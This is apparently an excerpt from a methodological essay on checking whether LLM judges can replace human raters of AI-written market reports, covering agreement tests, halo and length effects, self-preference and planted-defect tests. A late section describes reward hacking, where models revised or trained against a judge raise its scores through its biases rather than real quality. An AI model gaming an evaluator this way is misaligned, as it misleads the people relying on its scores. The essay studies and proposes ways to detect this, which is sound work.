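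Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated ratings, where they knew the right answers and could make the judge more or less accurate than the human raters. Among the better judges, 88% passed with 100 items and 98% with 200. Fewer than 5% of the worse judges passed at any sample size they tried. They recommend at least 100 items, each with three or more ratings.

They then ran it on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 18 models and 300 items per dataset. With a standard prompt that told the model to reason before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 95 (47%). That figure is probably too high, because the team picked each winning prompt after seeing its result on the same items. A majority vote over three prompts for every judge, which involves much less picking, gave 83 passes.

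The results depended heavily on the dataset. Every text model passed when predicting the star ratings in restaurant reviews, but none passed with any prompt when rating how persuasive a text was. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, so even it needed checking on each new task.

One dataset of photographs came with correct labels, so the test could be checked directly. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The quality of a report has no correct label, so the test can't be checked this way for reports.

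The two tests often give different results. On the nine datasets where both could be run, they differed in 26 of 94 cases, with the alt-test's margin set at 0.1. On SummEval, the one closest to grading reports, six of eleven models passed the alt-test and two passed AltRA-Test. The difference may come partly from the experts' many identical scores, since ties help a judge in the alt-test, while AltRA-Test's alpha corrects for chance agreement. A team should therefore choose one test in advance, or report both results if it runs both.

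### Two reviewers and twenty reports

MaRGen's check meets neither test's requirements:

| | Alt-test | AltRA-Test | MaRGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per item | At least 3 | At least 3 | 2 |
| Items | 50 to 100, more with a small margin | About 100 | 20 |
| Same raters across items | Yes, with at least 30 items each | Not needed | Yes |
| Agreement between people | To be reported, no minimum | Alpha of at least 0.2 | *r* = 0.53 for overall quality, alpha not reported |

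With only two reviewers, leaving one out means comparing both the judge and that reviewer with the one who remains. Calderon and colleagues say the alt-test can still be run this way but is less reliable, because there is no consensus to compare with and one reviewer's quirks can decide the result. AltRA-Test can't be run with two reviewers because it needs three human ratings of each report.

Twenty reports are also too few. If the judge were exactly as good as the absent reviewer, with as many ties as in the invented example, the p-value would be around 0.15 even with the generous margin for experts. For samples under 30, Calderon and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, but it can't make up for the missing data. MaRGen's judge might be as good as a third reviewer, but a check on twenty reports couldn't show it.

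A proper test would need about 100 reports with three ratings each. At half an hour per rating, that is 150 hours of reading. Under the alt-test, three people would read for 50 hours each. Under AltRA-Test, the team could split the work among ten people, who would each read 30 reports in 15 hours. If the reports came from several kinds of brief, the judge could pass on the whole set but fail on one kind. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately and correcting for all the comparisons together, so every domain needs enough reports.

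### Objections to the tests

The choice of margin can decide the result. With an alt-test margin above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. Even the recommended 0.2 is generous, because a judge can pass when it is further from the panel than the absent rater on 50 reports out of 100 and closer on only 31. Any cut-off involves a choice, but this one at least means something a client can discuss. The team should fix the margin before collecting ratings and explain it in terms of the consequences of a wrong score. It can also publish the smallest margin at which the judge would have passed, so that readers can apply a stricter standard if they want one.

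A mediocre judge could also pass if the team recruited careless raters, and AltRA-Test's margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues advise using experts where possible, publishing how well they agreed and using a smaller margin if they agreed poorly. Differences in leniency also widen AltRA-Test's margin, because they lower alpha. A short practice round before the main ratings would help reduce these differences.

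Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the panel. For example, a shared liking for long reports would help the judge pass. Omar and colleagues simulated people and judges who tended towards the same wrong answer, and only 2% of the worse judges passed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the simulated people still gave the right answer at least half the time. When most of a panel is wrong in the same way, its ratings contain no sign of the error. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as reports with planted faults or a panel of a different kind. A second panel would also show whether the judge can replace other kinds of rater. The judge that Narayanan tested on SummEval might pass against the experts, but probably not against the crowdworkers, whose ratings it barely tracked.

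Pooling everyone's ratings can also hide a group with different views. DICES-350 is a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Four models passed AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues drew panels from all the raters. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one also failed in two more groups. These failures were narrow, and a judge tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance. For market reports, the relevant groups might be consultants and the sellers who have to act on the advice. If both matter, each group needs at least three ratings per report. Where that costs too much, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the raters whose views the majority would otherwise outweigh.

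Both tests check whether a judge can replace one rater, but most teams want to replace the whole panel. AltRA-Test's mixed panel still contains two human ratings of every item. A judge as good as one rater is worse than the average of several, and running it several times won't make up the difference. A judge may be better than a single rater, and in 49 of AltRA-Test's 71 passes it raised the panel's agreement, but the test doesn't measure how many raters the judge could replace.

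A team can justify replacing the panel with the judge only if the judge predicts the panel's average rating as well as a second panel would. With four raters, the team can average two raters' scores and check whether the judge predicts that average as well as the other two raters' average does, then repeat this for every way of splitting the four into pairs. For MaRGen's overall ratings, the averages of two such pairs are expected to correlate at 0.69. The judge's correlation of 0.60 is too imprecise to show whether the judge matches a second pair or only a single extra reviewer, whose expected correlation is 0.61.

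## Which aspects of quality the judge may miss

A judge could predict a panel's overall ratings as well as a second panel would and still fail to detect wrong numbers or unworkable advice. This can happen when the aspects it detects correlate with the ones it misses. Careful authors tend to write clearly and check their figures, so a judge that responds only to clear writing will usually score more accurate reports higher.

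### How one visible feature can carry the overall score

In this invented example, a panel rates six reports for clarity and correctness, and overall quality is the mean of the two ratings. The judge's score equals the clarity rating, regardless of correctness.

| Report | Clarity | Correctness | Overall quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
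| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| E | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| F | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 8 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with overall quality but only 0.42 with correctness, and all of the latter comes from the link between correctness and clarity. A team that used this judge to pick the best report would choose F, which is very well written but mostly wrong.

More generally, suppose clarity and correctness vary equally and correlate at *ρ*. A judge that measures clarity perfectly and ignores correctness will then have a correlation with their mean of

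$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

This is 0.71 when the two aspects are unrelated and 0.89 when *ρ* is 0.6. In the second case the judge's correlation with correctness is also 0.6, so a decent correlation doesn't prove that the judge can recognise correctness. It would be better evidence if, among reports that people found equally clear, the judge gave higher scores to the more correct ones.

A *halo effect* occurs when a general impression, such as that of fluent prose, influences the ratings of separate aspects. People are prone to it too. A judge may be showing a halo effect if its scores for different aspects correlate with each other much more strongly than the panel's do, or if its score for one aspect follows the human ratings of another. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence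 interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Across the five models, the judge's average score for faithfulness had a Spearman's correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of coherence, but only 0.21 with human ratings of accuracy. Five models are far too few for a precise estimate, but researchers can make the same comparison in any study that rates several aspects.

### Length, detail and familiar style

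If people and the judge both prefer longer reports, their scores will correlate even if they agree on nothing else. The *partial correlation* estimates how much of the relation remains when length is held constant:

$$r_{JH \cdot L} = \frac{r_{JH} - r_{JL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{JL}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}}$$

If the judge's scores and the average human ratings correlate at 0.6, and both correlate with length at 0.5, controlling for length lowers the correlation between them to 0.47. If both correlate with length at 0.7, it falls to 0.22. But longer reports may also be better because they cover more ground, and then the adjustment removes some real quality, so it makes sense to report the correlation both with and without it.

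Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, found that longer reports on a cyclone covered more of the expected information (a correlation of 0.53) but had lower BERTScores (-0.45). BERTScore was negatively correlated with coverage (-0.43), though this correlation weakened to -0.25 after controlling for length.

Koshkin and colleagues don't report how either set of scores relates to length. MaRGen's twenty final reports had the same maximum length, so length may have had little effect on their scores. It could have had more effect on the comparisons between drafts. Sections of the first drafts were often too short, and the Writer was good at expanding them when the Reviewer asked, so the later versions that won nearly every comparison with first drafts were probably also longer.

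Extra detail can raise scores even when the underlying idea stays the same. *InsightPro* expanded short summaries of research ideas into fuller plans, keeping the core problem and mechanism fixed, and the LLM judges then gave higher scores for soundness and proposal quality. Some of this increase is reasonable, because nobody can check an assumption that the text leaves out, and the quality score included specificity. But a thorough write-up can also raise the soundness score of a weak idea.

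A judge may also prefer text that it would have been likely to write itself. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Predictable text has low perplexity. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, used perplexity as a quality score on eight collections of human-rated texts and compared it with scores from prompted judges. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the human ratings on four of the 34 criteria.

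| Criterion | Perplexity, no prompt | Prompt asking for general quality | Prompt with full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Insightfulness | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Perplexity matched human ratings of readability and fluency better than the prompted judges did, even though it involves no instructions about quality. Murugadoss and colleagues compared both methods with people but not with each other, so the study doesn't show that the prompted judges were rewarding predictability. A researcher could test this by checking whether a judge's scores still follow perplexity among texts that people rated equally. The models also date from 2024. Still, the results show that a fairly good correlation on surface qualities requires very little understanding of the text. On groundedness, which depends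 on the facts given to the writer, perplexity barely correlated with the human ratings (0.01 to 0.11), while GPT-4 Turbo reached about 0.36.

*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is easier to test when two judges score work from several models. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored ideas from five models. Averaged across contribution, importance, soundness and novelty, GPT-6 Astra's published scores were about 0.3 points higher than Opus's for ideas from each of the other four models, but about 0.45 points higher for its own ideas. The extra 0.15 suggests a mild self-preference, although Opus could instead be underrating GPT-6 Astra's ideas. Expert ratings of each model's ideas would show which explanation is right.

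Self-preference matters little for MaRGen's correlation because one model wrote all the rated reports. It would matter much more if the team used the same judge to compare MaRGen's reports with a consultant's.

### Factual support

It is hard to tell from a report alone whether its statements are true. In Kumar's study, two language models used social media posts to write situation reports on five disasters. Humanitarian agencies use such reports to coordinate relief. Kumar drew on professional reports to list 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, displacement and funding, and had LLM judges mark each as absent, partial or present.

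By this measure, the machine reports looked complete. On Cyclone Idai, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, the best group of machine reports scored 0.827 and the professional reports scored 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. With GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, the professional reports scored slightly higher, at 0.845 against 0.819.

But in the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Between 85% and 90% of the numbers in the machine reports also appeared in the posts, so most were not invented. The posts lacked most of the official figures, so a better writer could not have supplied them. A judge that sees only the finished report cannot tell that these figures are missing.

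A general quality score did not reliably track completeness either. Kumar had Gemini rate the machine reports from 1 to 10, considering usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility. The score's correlation with completeness was 0.25 for Idai and negative for the other two main disasters. Two results first looked significant, but neither remained so after a correction for multiple tests.

Kumar also marked 100 items by hand without seeing the judges' answers. Luna's kappa with these marks was 0.76 on professional reports but 0.47 on machine reports, while Gemini's fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. These figures are rough because they rest on 50 items of each kind and one annotator, who had also approved the list of categories. Still, a team that had checked Luna only on professional reports would have been too confident about its marks for machine reports.

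Judges can also interpret "supported" too literally. Han and colleagues had people rate 60 of the interpretations from the teacher interviews, with three ratings for each, and compared these with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. After an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not said so explicitly. The judge was more lenient than people when another model turned a brief remark about being a "math teacher" into a description of extensive teaching experience, giving it 5 where people gave it 2.22.

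Han and colleagues picked these cases because the disagreement was large, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. But they point to a risk for market reports, where the most useful conclusions are inferences from the data. A judge that marks down sound inferences would favour reports that only repeat the tables.

### Correctness of the analysis

A report can quote every figure accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a judge usually has to be able to do the analysis itself to notice. Murugadoss and colleagues compared models' scores with human ratings of the logical correctness of solutions to problems such as mathematics and coding. The correlation was 0.68 for GPT-4, 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 gave low scores to wrong solutions, while the weaker models often rated them very good. Current models can solve much harder problems, so they should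 also catch many more errors of this kind.

Evidence from law is mixed. The model judges of German legal case solutions described earlier reached correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 for correctness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took a Polish qualifying exam for members of the board that hears public procurement appeals, and another model's grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee. Three models are too few to show much about how well a judge ranks answers, but the difference is a reason not to trust the grades themselves.

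MaRGen did not test correctness. The closest dimension is justification, which measures whether the conclusions are "strongly supported by the data provided". If the Researcher failed to exclude cancelled orders and the report drew sound conclusions from the inflated sales, it would deserve a high score for justification, but the client would still get bad advice. The correlation of 0.60 between pairwise scores and justification is therefore little evidence of whether the judge would catch a faulty database query.

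### Originality

Originality is hard to judge because it depends on what other people already know. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) concluded in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* that language models could not yet evaluate research ideas reliably. The models agreed with expert reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with one another. The ideas that experts picked from the machine's output also scored higher than the ones a model picked. This study led the MaRGen team to try pairwise scoring.

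A much larger study reached a similar result with models from 2025. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from questions in the scientists' own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three LLM judges used the same instructions and scale, but none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on novelty, feasibility or the probability of being true. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly.

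Noise explains part of this, because the comparison was with single scientists' ratings. If two scientists' ratings would correlate at 0.3, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with one scientist's ratings at only about 0.55. But noise doesn't explain why the judges rated machine-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a scale of 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine-generated hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings didn't support that preference. The hypotheses came from 26 models, so a judge's preference for its own output can't fully explain it either.

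Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist found more novel 69% of the time, while judges without this training that compared two hypotheses directly did so 53% to 61% of the time. So experts' views on novelty are partly predictable, and the judges without this training missed something they could in principle have learned.

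Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of judging novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions from published papers with the best of five questions written by GPT-5.5. Two experts agreed on which question was less obvious 60% of the time, but an expert and an LLM judge agreed as little as 22% of the time. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that plausible changes to the prompt could move a novelty judge's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and that a change that helped one model could push another below chance. Looking up related papers and allowing more reasoning helped little.

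Other studies are more favourable. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with two annotators on which proposal was more original in about 72% of some 60 comparisons. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tested a novelty scorer on 98 human-rated ideas and found that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though the scorer had an advantage because it was compared with a combined human score.

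MaRGen defines originality less strictly, as going beyond basic analysis. A judge can recognise basic analysis without knowledge of the research literature, but it can't determine whether an insight is new to the client without information about what the client already knows.

### Feasibility and balance

MaRGen's feasibility statement covers whether the recommendations are "specific, measurable and feasible". The first two are visible in the text, but the third depends on the client's budget, staff and suppliers. A plan to double advertising in six weeks is specific and measurable even if the client can't pay for it. Combining the three qualities in one statement may partly explain why the judge's scores correlate poorly with people's ratings on this dimension.

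In the management study, *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, 16 managers and an LLM judge rated advice on ten business scenarios from 1 to 5. The intervals in the table use the formula given earlier for Spearman's correlation.

| Dimension | Spearman's correlation | 95% interval | Managers' mean | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 4.45 | 3.30 |
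| Keeping to the stated constraints | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 4.66 | 3.20 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.70 | 0.04 to 0.93 | 4.59 | 3.50 |
| Actionability | 0.53 | -0.20 to 0.88 | 4.61 | 4.10 |

Near-ceiling scores, the study's explanation for the low correlation on actionability, can't be the whole explanation, because the managers' mean score was just as high for keeping to constraints, where the correlation was 0.90. The judge's scores were highest for actionability, so a lack of variation in them may have mattered more. With only ten scenarios, the differences among the four correlations may be due to chance.

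The same study also compared advice on vague tasks with advice on the same tasks after experts had clarified them. With clarification, the judge's mean score for keeping to constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, but its actionability scores hardly changed. Advice based on guesses can evidently look as actionable as advice based on facts.

Only MaRGen has figures for balance, and the two scoring methods gave very different ones. The Researcher is prompted for possible risks and trade-offs, so most reports probably mention some. Checking that a report has a section on risks is much easier than judging whether it names the risk most likely to ruin the plan. Kumar guarded against a similar problem by giving no credit for headings with nothing beneath them, though this barely changed the scores.

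### Clarity and layout

MaRGen's judge did poorly on clarity with both scoring methods, although clarity ought to be the easiest dimension for a language model. This is possibly because current models nearly always write fluently, so a judge can detect little difference between their texts. In the interview study, the judge gave 59 of 60 interpretations the maximum score for coherence, generally because it found no contradictions.

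People can find a fluent report hard to follow. MaRGen's early drafts contained unexplained technical terms and some product names in other scripts, which hinder a human reader but hardly affect a model that knows the terms and reads the scripts. The human ratings of clarity may also be noisy. The paper gives no agreement figure for clarity alone, so nobody can estimate how closely a model's scores could match those ratings.

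Nobody has compared the judge's layout scores with people's. The model receives each page as a 600-by-600-pixel image, so an eight-point label on a chart is only about six pixels tall. The model can see that a page is crowded but may not be able to read the chart. The Reviewer also sometimes asked for changes to a figure in the wrong section. A perfect 10 for layout is therefore weak evidence that a client could read the charts.

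### Reporting results by dimension

Separate results for each dimension are worth publishing, but only with their intervals. This table adds the intervals to MaRGen's correlations:

| Dimension | Pairwise scoring | Individual scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality | 0.49 (0.06 to 0.77) | 0.37 (-0.09 to 0.70) |
| Justification | 0.60 (0.21 to 0.82) | 0.18 (-0.28 to 0.58) |
| Clarity | 0.04 (-0.41 to 0.47) | 0.16 (-0.30 to 0.56) |
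| Feasibility | 0.29 (-0.18 to 0.65) | 0.20 (-0.27 to 0.59) |
| Balance | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.79) | 0.13 (-0.33 to 0.54) |

All the intervals in each column overlap. Suppose a judge were equally good at all six dimensions, with a true correlation of 0.5 on each. With 20 reports, the highest and lowest measured correlations would still differ by about 0.4 on average if their errors were independent, and by about 0.3 if the errors correlated at 0.5. The gap between justification and clarity in the pairwise column is 0.56, so the poor result for clarity may be more than chance. The order of the other four dimensions means very little.

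A useless judge can also appear to track one aspect of quality by chance. If its scores were unrelated to all six criteria and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant correlation at the 5% level would be 1 - 0.95⁶, or 26%. Small studies of this kind are still common. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three doctoral students rated 20 ideas for quality and two kinds of novelty. Separating the three ratings was sensible, but 20 ideas are too few to show which rating the judge matches best.

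For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, a team would need about 220 reports if the errors in the two correlations are independent, and about 110 if the errors correlate at 0.5. Teams with fewer reports can name in advance the one or two dimensions that matter most and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Planting one defect at a time

A cheaper way to find defects the judge misses is to damage good reports deliberately. The team copies each report, adds one defect to the copy, and has the judge compare the two versions in both orders. Because the versions are otherwise identical, differences in quality between reports don't add noise.

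| Dimension | Defect to plant | What the judge needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Factual support | A sales figure that contradicts the database | The query results |
| Correctness | A seasonal rise in sales attributed to a price cut | Sales for earlier years |
| Originality | The main insight replaced by one the client already stated | The client's brief |
| Feasibility | A recommendation that costs more than the client can spend | The client's budget |
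| Balance | The most serious risk removed, with the heading left in place | The report and the brief |
| Clarity | Definitions removed and paragraphs out of order | The report |
| Layout | Overlapping labels on a chart | Page images at a readable size |

With 20 pairs, each an original and a copy with a planted defect, the judge has to pick the original at least 15 times for the result to be significant (p = 0.04). If it does so 18 times, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 68% to 99%. A few copies with harmless rewording show whether it favors unedited text regardless of quality, and copies padded with empty sentences show whether it favors longer text. People should read some of the pairs, since a defect that no reader would mind is a poor test. Planted defects are often cruder than natural ones, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

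If the judge scores dimensions separately, this test can also reveal a halo effect. A wrong sales figure should lower the score for factual support but leave the clarity score roughly unchanged. If all the scores fall together, they probably reflect a single general impression of the text.

Testing a second judge from another model family helps detect self-preference. In Kumar's study, Gemini's general quality ratings correlated with completeness at 0.25 when Gemini also scored completeness, and at 0.17 when a model from another family did. The difference is small, but it shows how two scores from one family can agree partly because of tendencies common to that family. Adding a second family does not protect against preferences that most models share, such as the preference for machine-generated hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found.

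Access to the data helps more than another opinion when checking factual claims. MaRGen keeps every database query, so ordinary software can rerun the queries and compare the results with the numbers in the report, and the judge only has to assess what the numbers mean. Even simple matching needs spot checks. Kumar inspected 25 official figures that a program had found in the social media posts, and only four referred to the same thing in both places. The rest were coincidences between common numbers.

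## Using the scores after the check

A judge that misses some defects can still be worth using. The correlation from the check gives a fair estimate of the benefit when a team uses the judge to pick the best of several finished drafts. The estimate is less reliable when the team revises drafts to raise their scores, and the correlation doesn't show whether a difference between two systems is real.

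### Picking the best of several drafts

Express the judge's scores and the average human ratings in standard deviations from their means. If the two are jointly normal, a draft's human rating equals *r* times its judge score, plus a remainder unrelated to the judge score. Choosing the draft with the highest judge score leaves that remainder at zero on average, so the expected gain over a random draft is

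$$\text{gain} = r \times m_n \times s_H$$

Here $s_H$ is the standard deviation of the average human ratings, and $m_n$ is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $m_n$ is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

With MaRGen's correlation of 0.6, picking the draft with the highest model score out of ten should raise the human rating by 0.92 standard deviations. The interval for the correlation is 0.21 to 0.82, so the gain could be from 0.33 to 1.27. If the human averages had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the gain would be 1.1 points, with a range of 0.4 to 1.5.

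A judge that predicted the panel's ratings perfectly would gain the full 1.54, so *r* is also the share of the possible improvement that a judge captures. Landesberg's judge captured 21% when choosing among four answers, a little less than the 27% its within-prompt correlation of 0.27 predicts. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, because at least two answers shared the top score in 99% of cases. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

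When the judge picks the best of ten reports, its score overstates the winner's quality. The winner is 1.54 standard deviations above average by the judge's scores but only 0.92 by human ratings, so a team shouldn't present the judge's score as the report's quality.

The gain shrinks quickly as the candidates become more alike. If they vary half as much as the reports in the check did, $s_H$ halves and range restriction lowers the correlation from 0.6 to 0.35. The gain then falls from 0.92 to 0.27 of the original standard deviation. This matters less for MaRGen, whose candidates resemble the rated reports.

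Selecting by score also favours extreme drafts, and a small check contains few of them. For example, one draft in 50 might have a feature that earns a top score but makes the draft worse, such as an impressive table of invented forecasts. A check on twenty reports would include no such draft two-thirds of the time. At least one would appear among ten candidates 18% of the time, and among a hundred candidates 87% of the time. Generating more candidates could then make the chosen report worse, although the formula predicts a steady gain.

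Using scores to choose among versions of a text can work well for prose. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), language models wrote 100 short drafts and then 20 edited versions of each. A scoring model trained on professional writers' edits picked the version it scored highest. Nine professional writers then ranked the chosen edit, a random edit and the first draft, with three writers judging each set. On average, the chosen edit ranked 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26, where 1 is best. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. Most language models used as judges lack this scoring model's training, however. On a benchmark of writing quality, it chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt.

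A team can test its own selection by showing a panel of readers the highest-scoring of ten drafts and a random rejected one, without saying which is which. If the scores correlate with average human ratings at 0.6, the panel should prefer the chosen draft about 79% of the time, and 30 briefs would usually be enough to detect that preference. If the correlation is only 0.21, the panel would prefer the chosen draft about 60% of the time, and the test would need nearly 200 briefs.

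### Revising or training against the judge

Revision creates new texts, while the correlation describes texts written before anyone tried to raise their scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score for a text *y* as

$$J(y) = Q(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where *Q* is true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases and *ε* is noise. In the original sample, *B* may vary so little that it hardly affects the correlation. But a writer who keeps whatever raises *J* will raise *B* as well as *Q*, and will raise mostly *B* if that is easier. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for a rise in score that comes from *B*.

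Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this while training a small language model to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, checked the same answers, but their judgments were not used in training. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

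| Judge used in training | Agreement with the stronger models before training, medical | New credits they all rejected, medical | New credits they all rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit that GPT-4o-mini gave was wrong, despite its 83% agreement. Its scores kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

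The better judge prevented most of this, but it couldn't make up for gaps in the criteria. Judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The reference here is a panel of models, though each agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

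Few studies have people rate every round of revision. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early one that did. The same model revised each of 23 college application essays five times and scored the results. Three people with a background in the humanities rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both. GPT-4 also scored its revisions higher than people did, but the human ratings of its later versions rose.

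The gap between the model's scores and the human ratings seems to have come more from the exchange between author and judge than from the judge's preferences about writing. When Pan and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5 essays to the same model without the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

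MaRGen's review loop resembles the riskier arrangement because the Reviewer's input includes its earlier reviews and the Writer's replies, which could explain part of the rise in its scores. Koshkin and colleagues compared versions blind, without that conversation, and Pan's result suggests that removing it helps a good deal. But the same model made the comparisons, so twenty blind human comparisons between first and final drafts would be a better test.

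Another explanation is that a second attempt helps regardless of the feedback. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven recent models wrote small research projects, graded one another's work and revised twice. The average grade rose from 59% to 76%. With one weak writer excluded, final projects scored 78% with feedback and 74% when the writer had the same time to revise but no feedback. The share of projects whose code ran and whose paper compiled, which doesn't depend on a grader's taste, rose from 73% to 79% with feedback and to 80% without it. About half of the difference in grades between rounds was within the graders' noise, and models graded their own work about 9 points higher than other models did. A MaRGen version revised without the Reviewer's comments would show how much those comments add.

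Optimising against a judge can still produce texts that people prefer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), judges and people compared a model's answers before and after training, without knowing which was which. The majority of four LLM judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. For the human majority, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. People called more ties, but when they had a preference, they favoured the trained model at least as often as the judges did. The annotators were not experts and the test was small. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), human experts scored written greetings, and a model trained against an LLM judge had the highest average on every dimension.

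Automatic scores are less helpful for choosing between two trained models of similar quality. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two versions of a writing model, and each version scored higher on one of the two automatic benchmarks. People preferred one version in 28 comparisons and the other in 18, and saw no difference in 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18).

A team can watch for reward hacking by adding a second judge that plays no part in the revision. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from a different family to score the same outputs every 20 training steps. A constant gap between the two judges may only mean that one is more lenient, but a growing gap is a warning. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), 30 papers revised with one AI reviewer's feedback gained 1.16 points from that reviewer but only 0.65 from an independent one. Both figures use each paper's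 best revision, which inflates them somewhat.

Rewriting the judge's prompt is a less dependable remedy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that found, without human guidance, keywords that a judge rewarded. It also reports that six rounds of refining a judge of code quality against 54 expert labels left exact agreement no higher than the initial 46.3%.

Some good texts may never reach a high score. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), most of the human-written papers that still scored fairly low after six rounds of revision were about limitations or risks. A market report that tells a client to abandon a product might also keep scoring low, and revising it until it scores well could soften the advice. It is therefore worth having people read the reports whose scores improve least, as well as those that score highest.

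### Why good agreement doesn't prevent false findings

Suppose two systems write equally well, but the judge gives system B an extra 0.1 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, this bias accounts for only about a quarter of one percent of their variance, so it barely affects the correlation with human ratings. But its effect on a significance test depends on the number of reports.

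| Reports from each system | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | over 99% |

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the gap between the judge's averages, but that estimate still includes the judge's bias. With enough reports, the test will almost certainly show a difference even when none exists.

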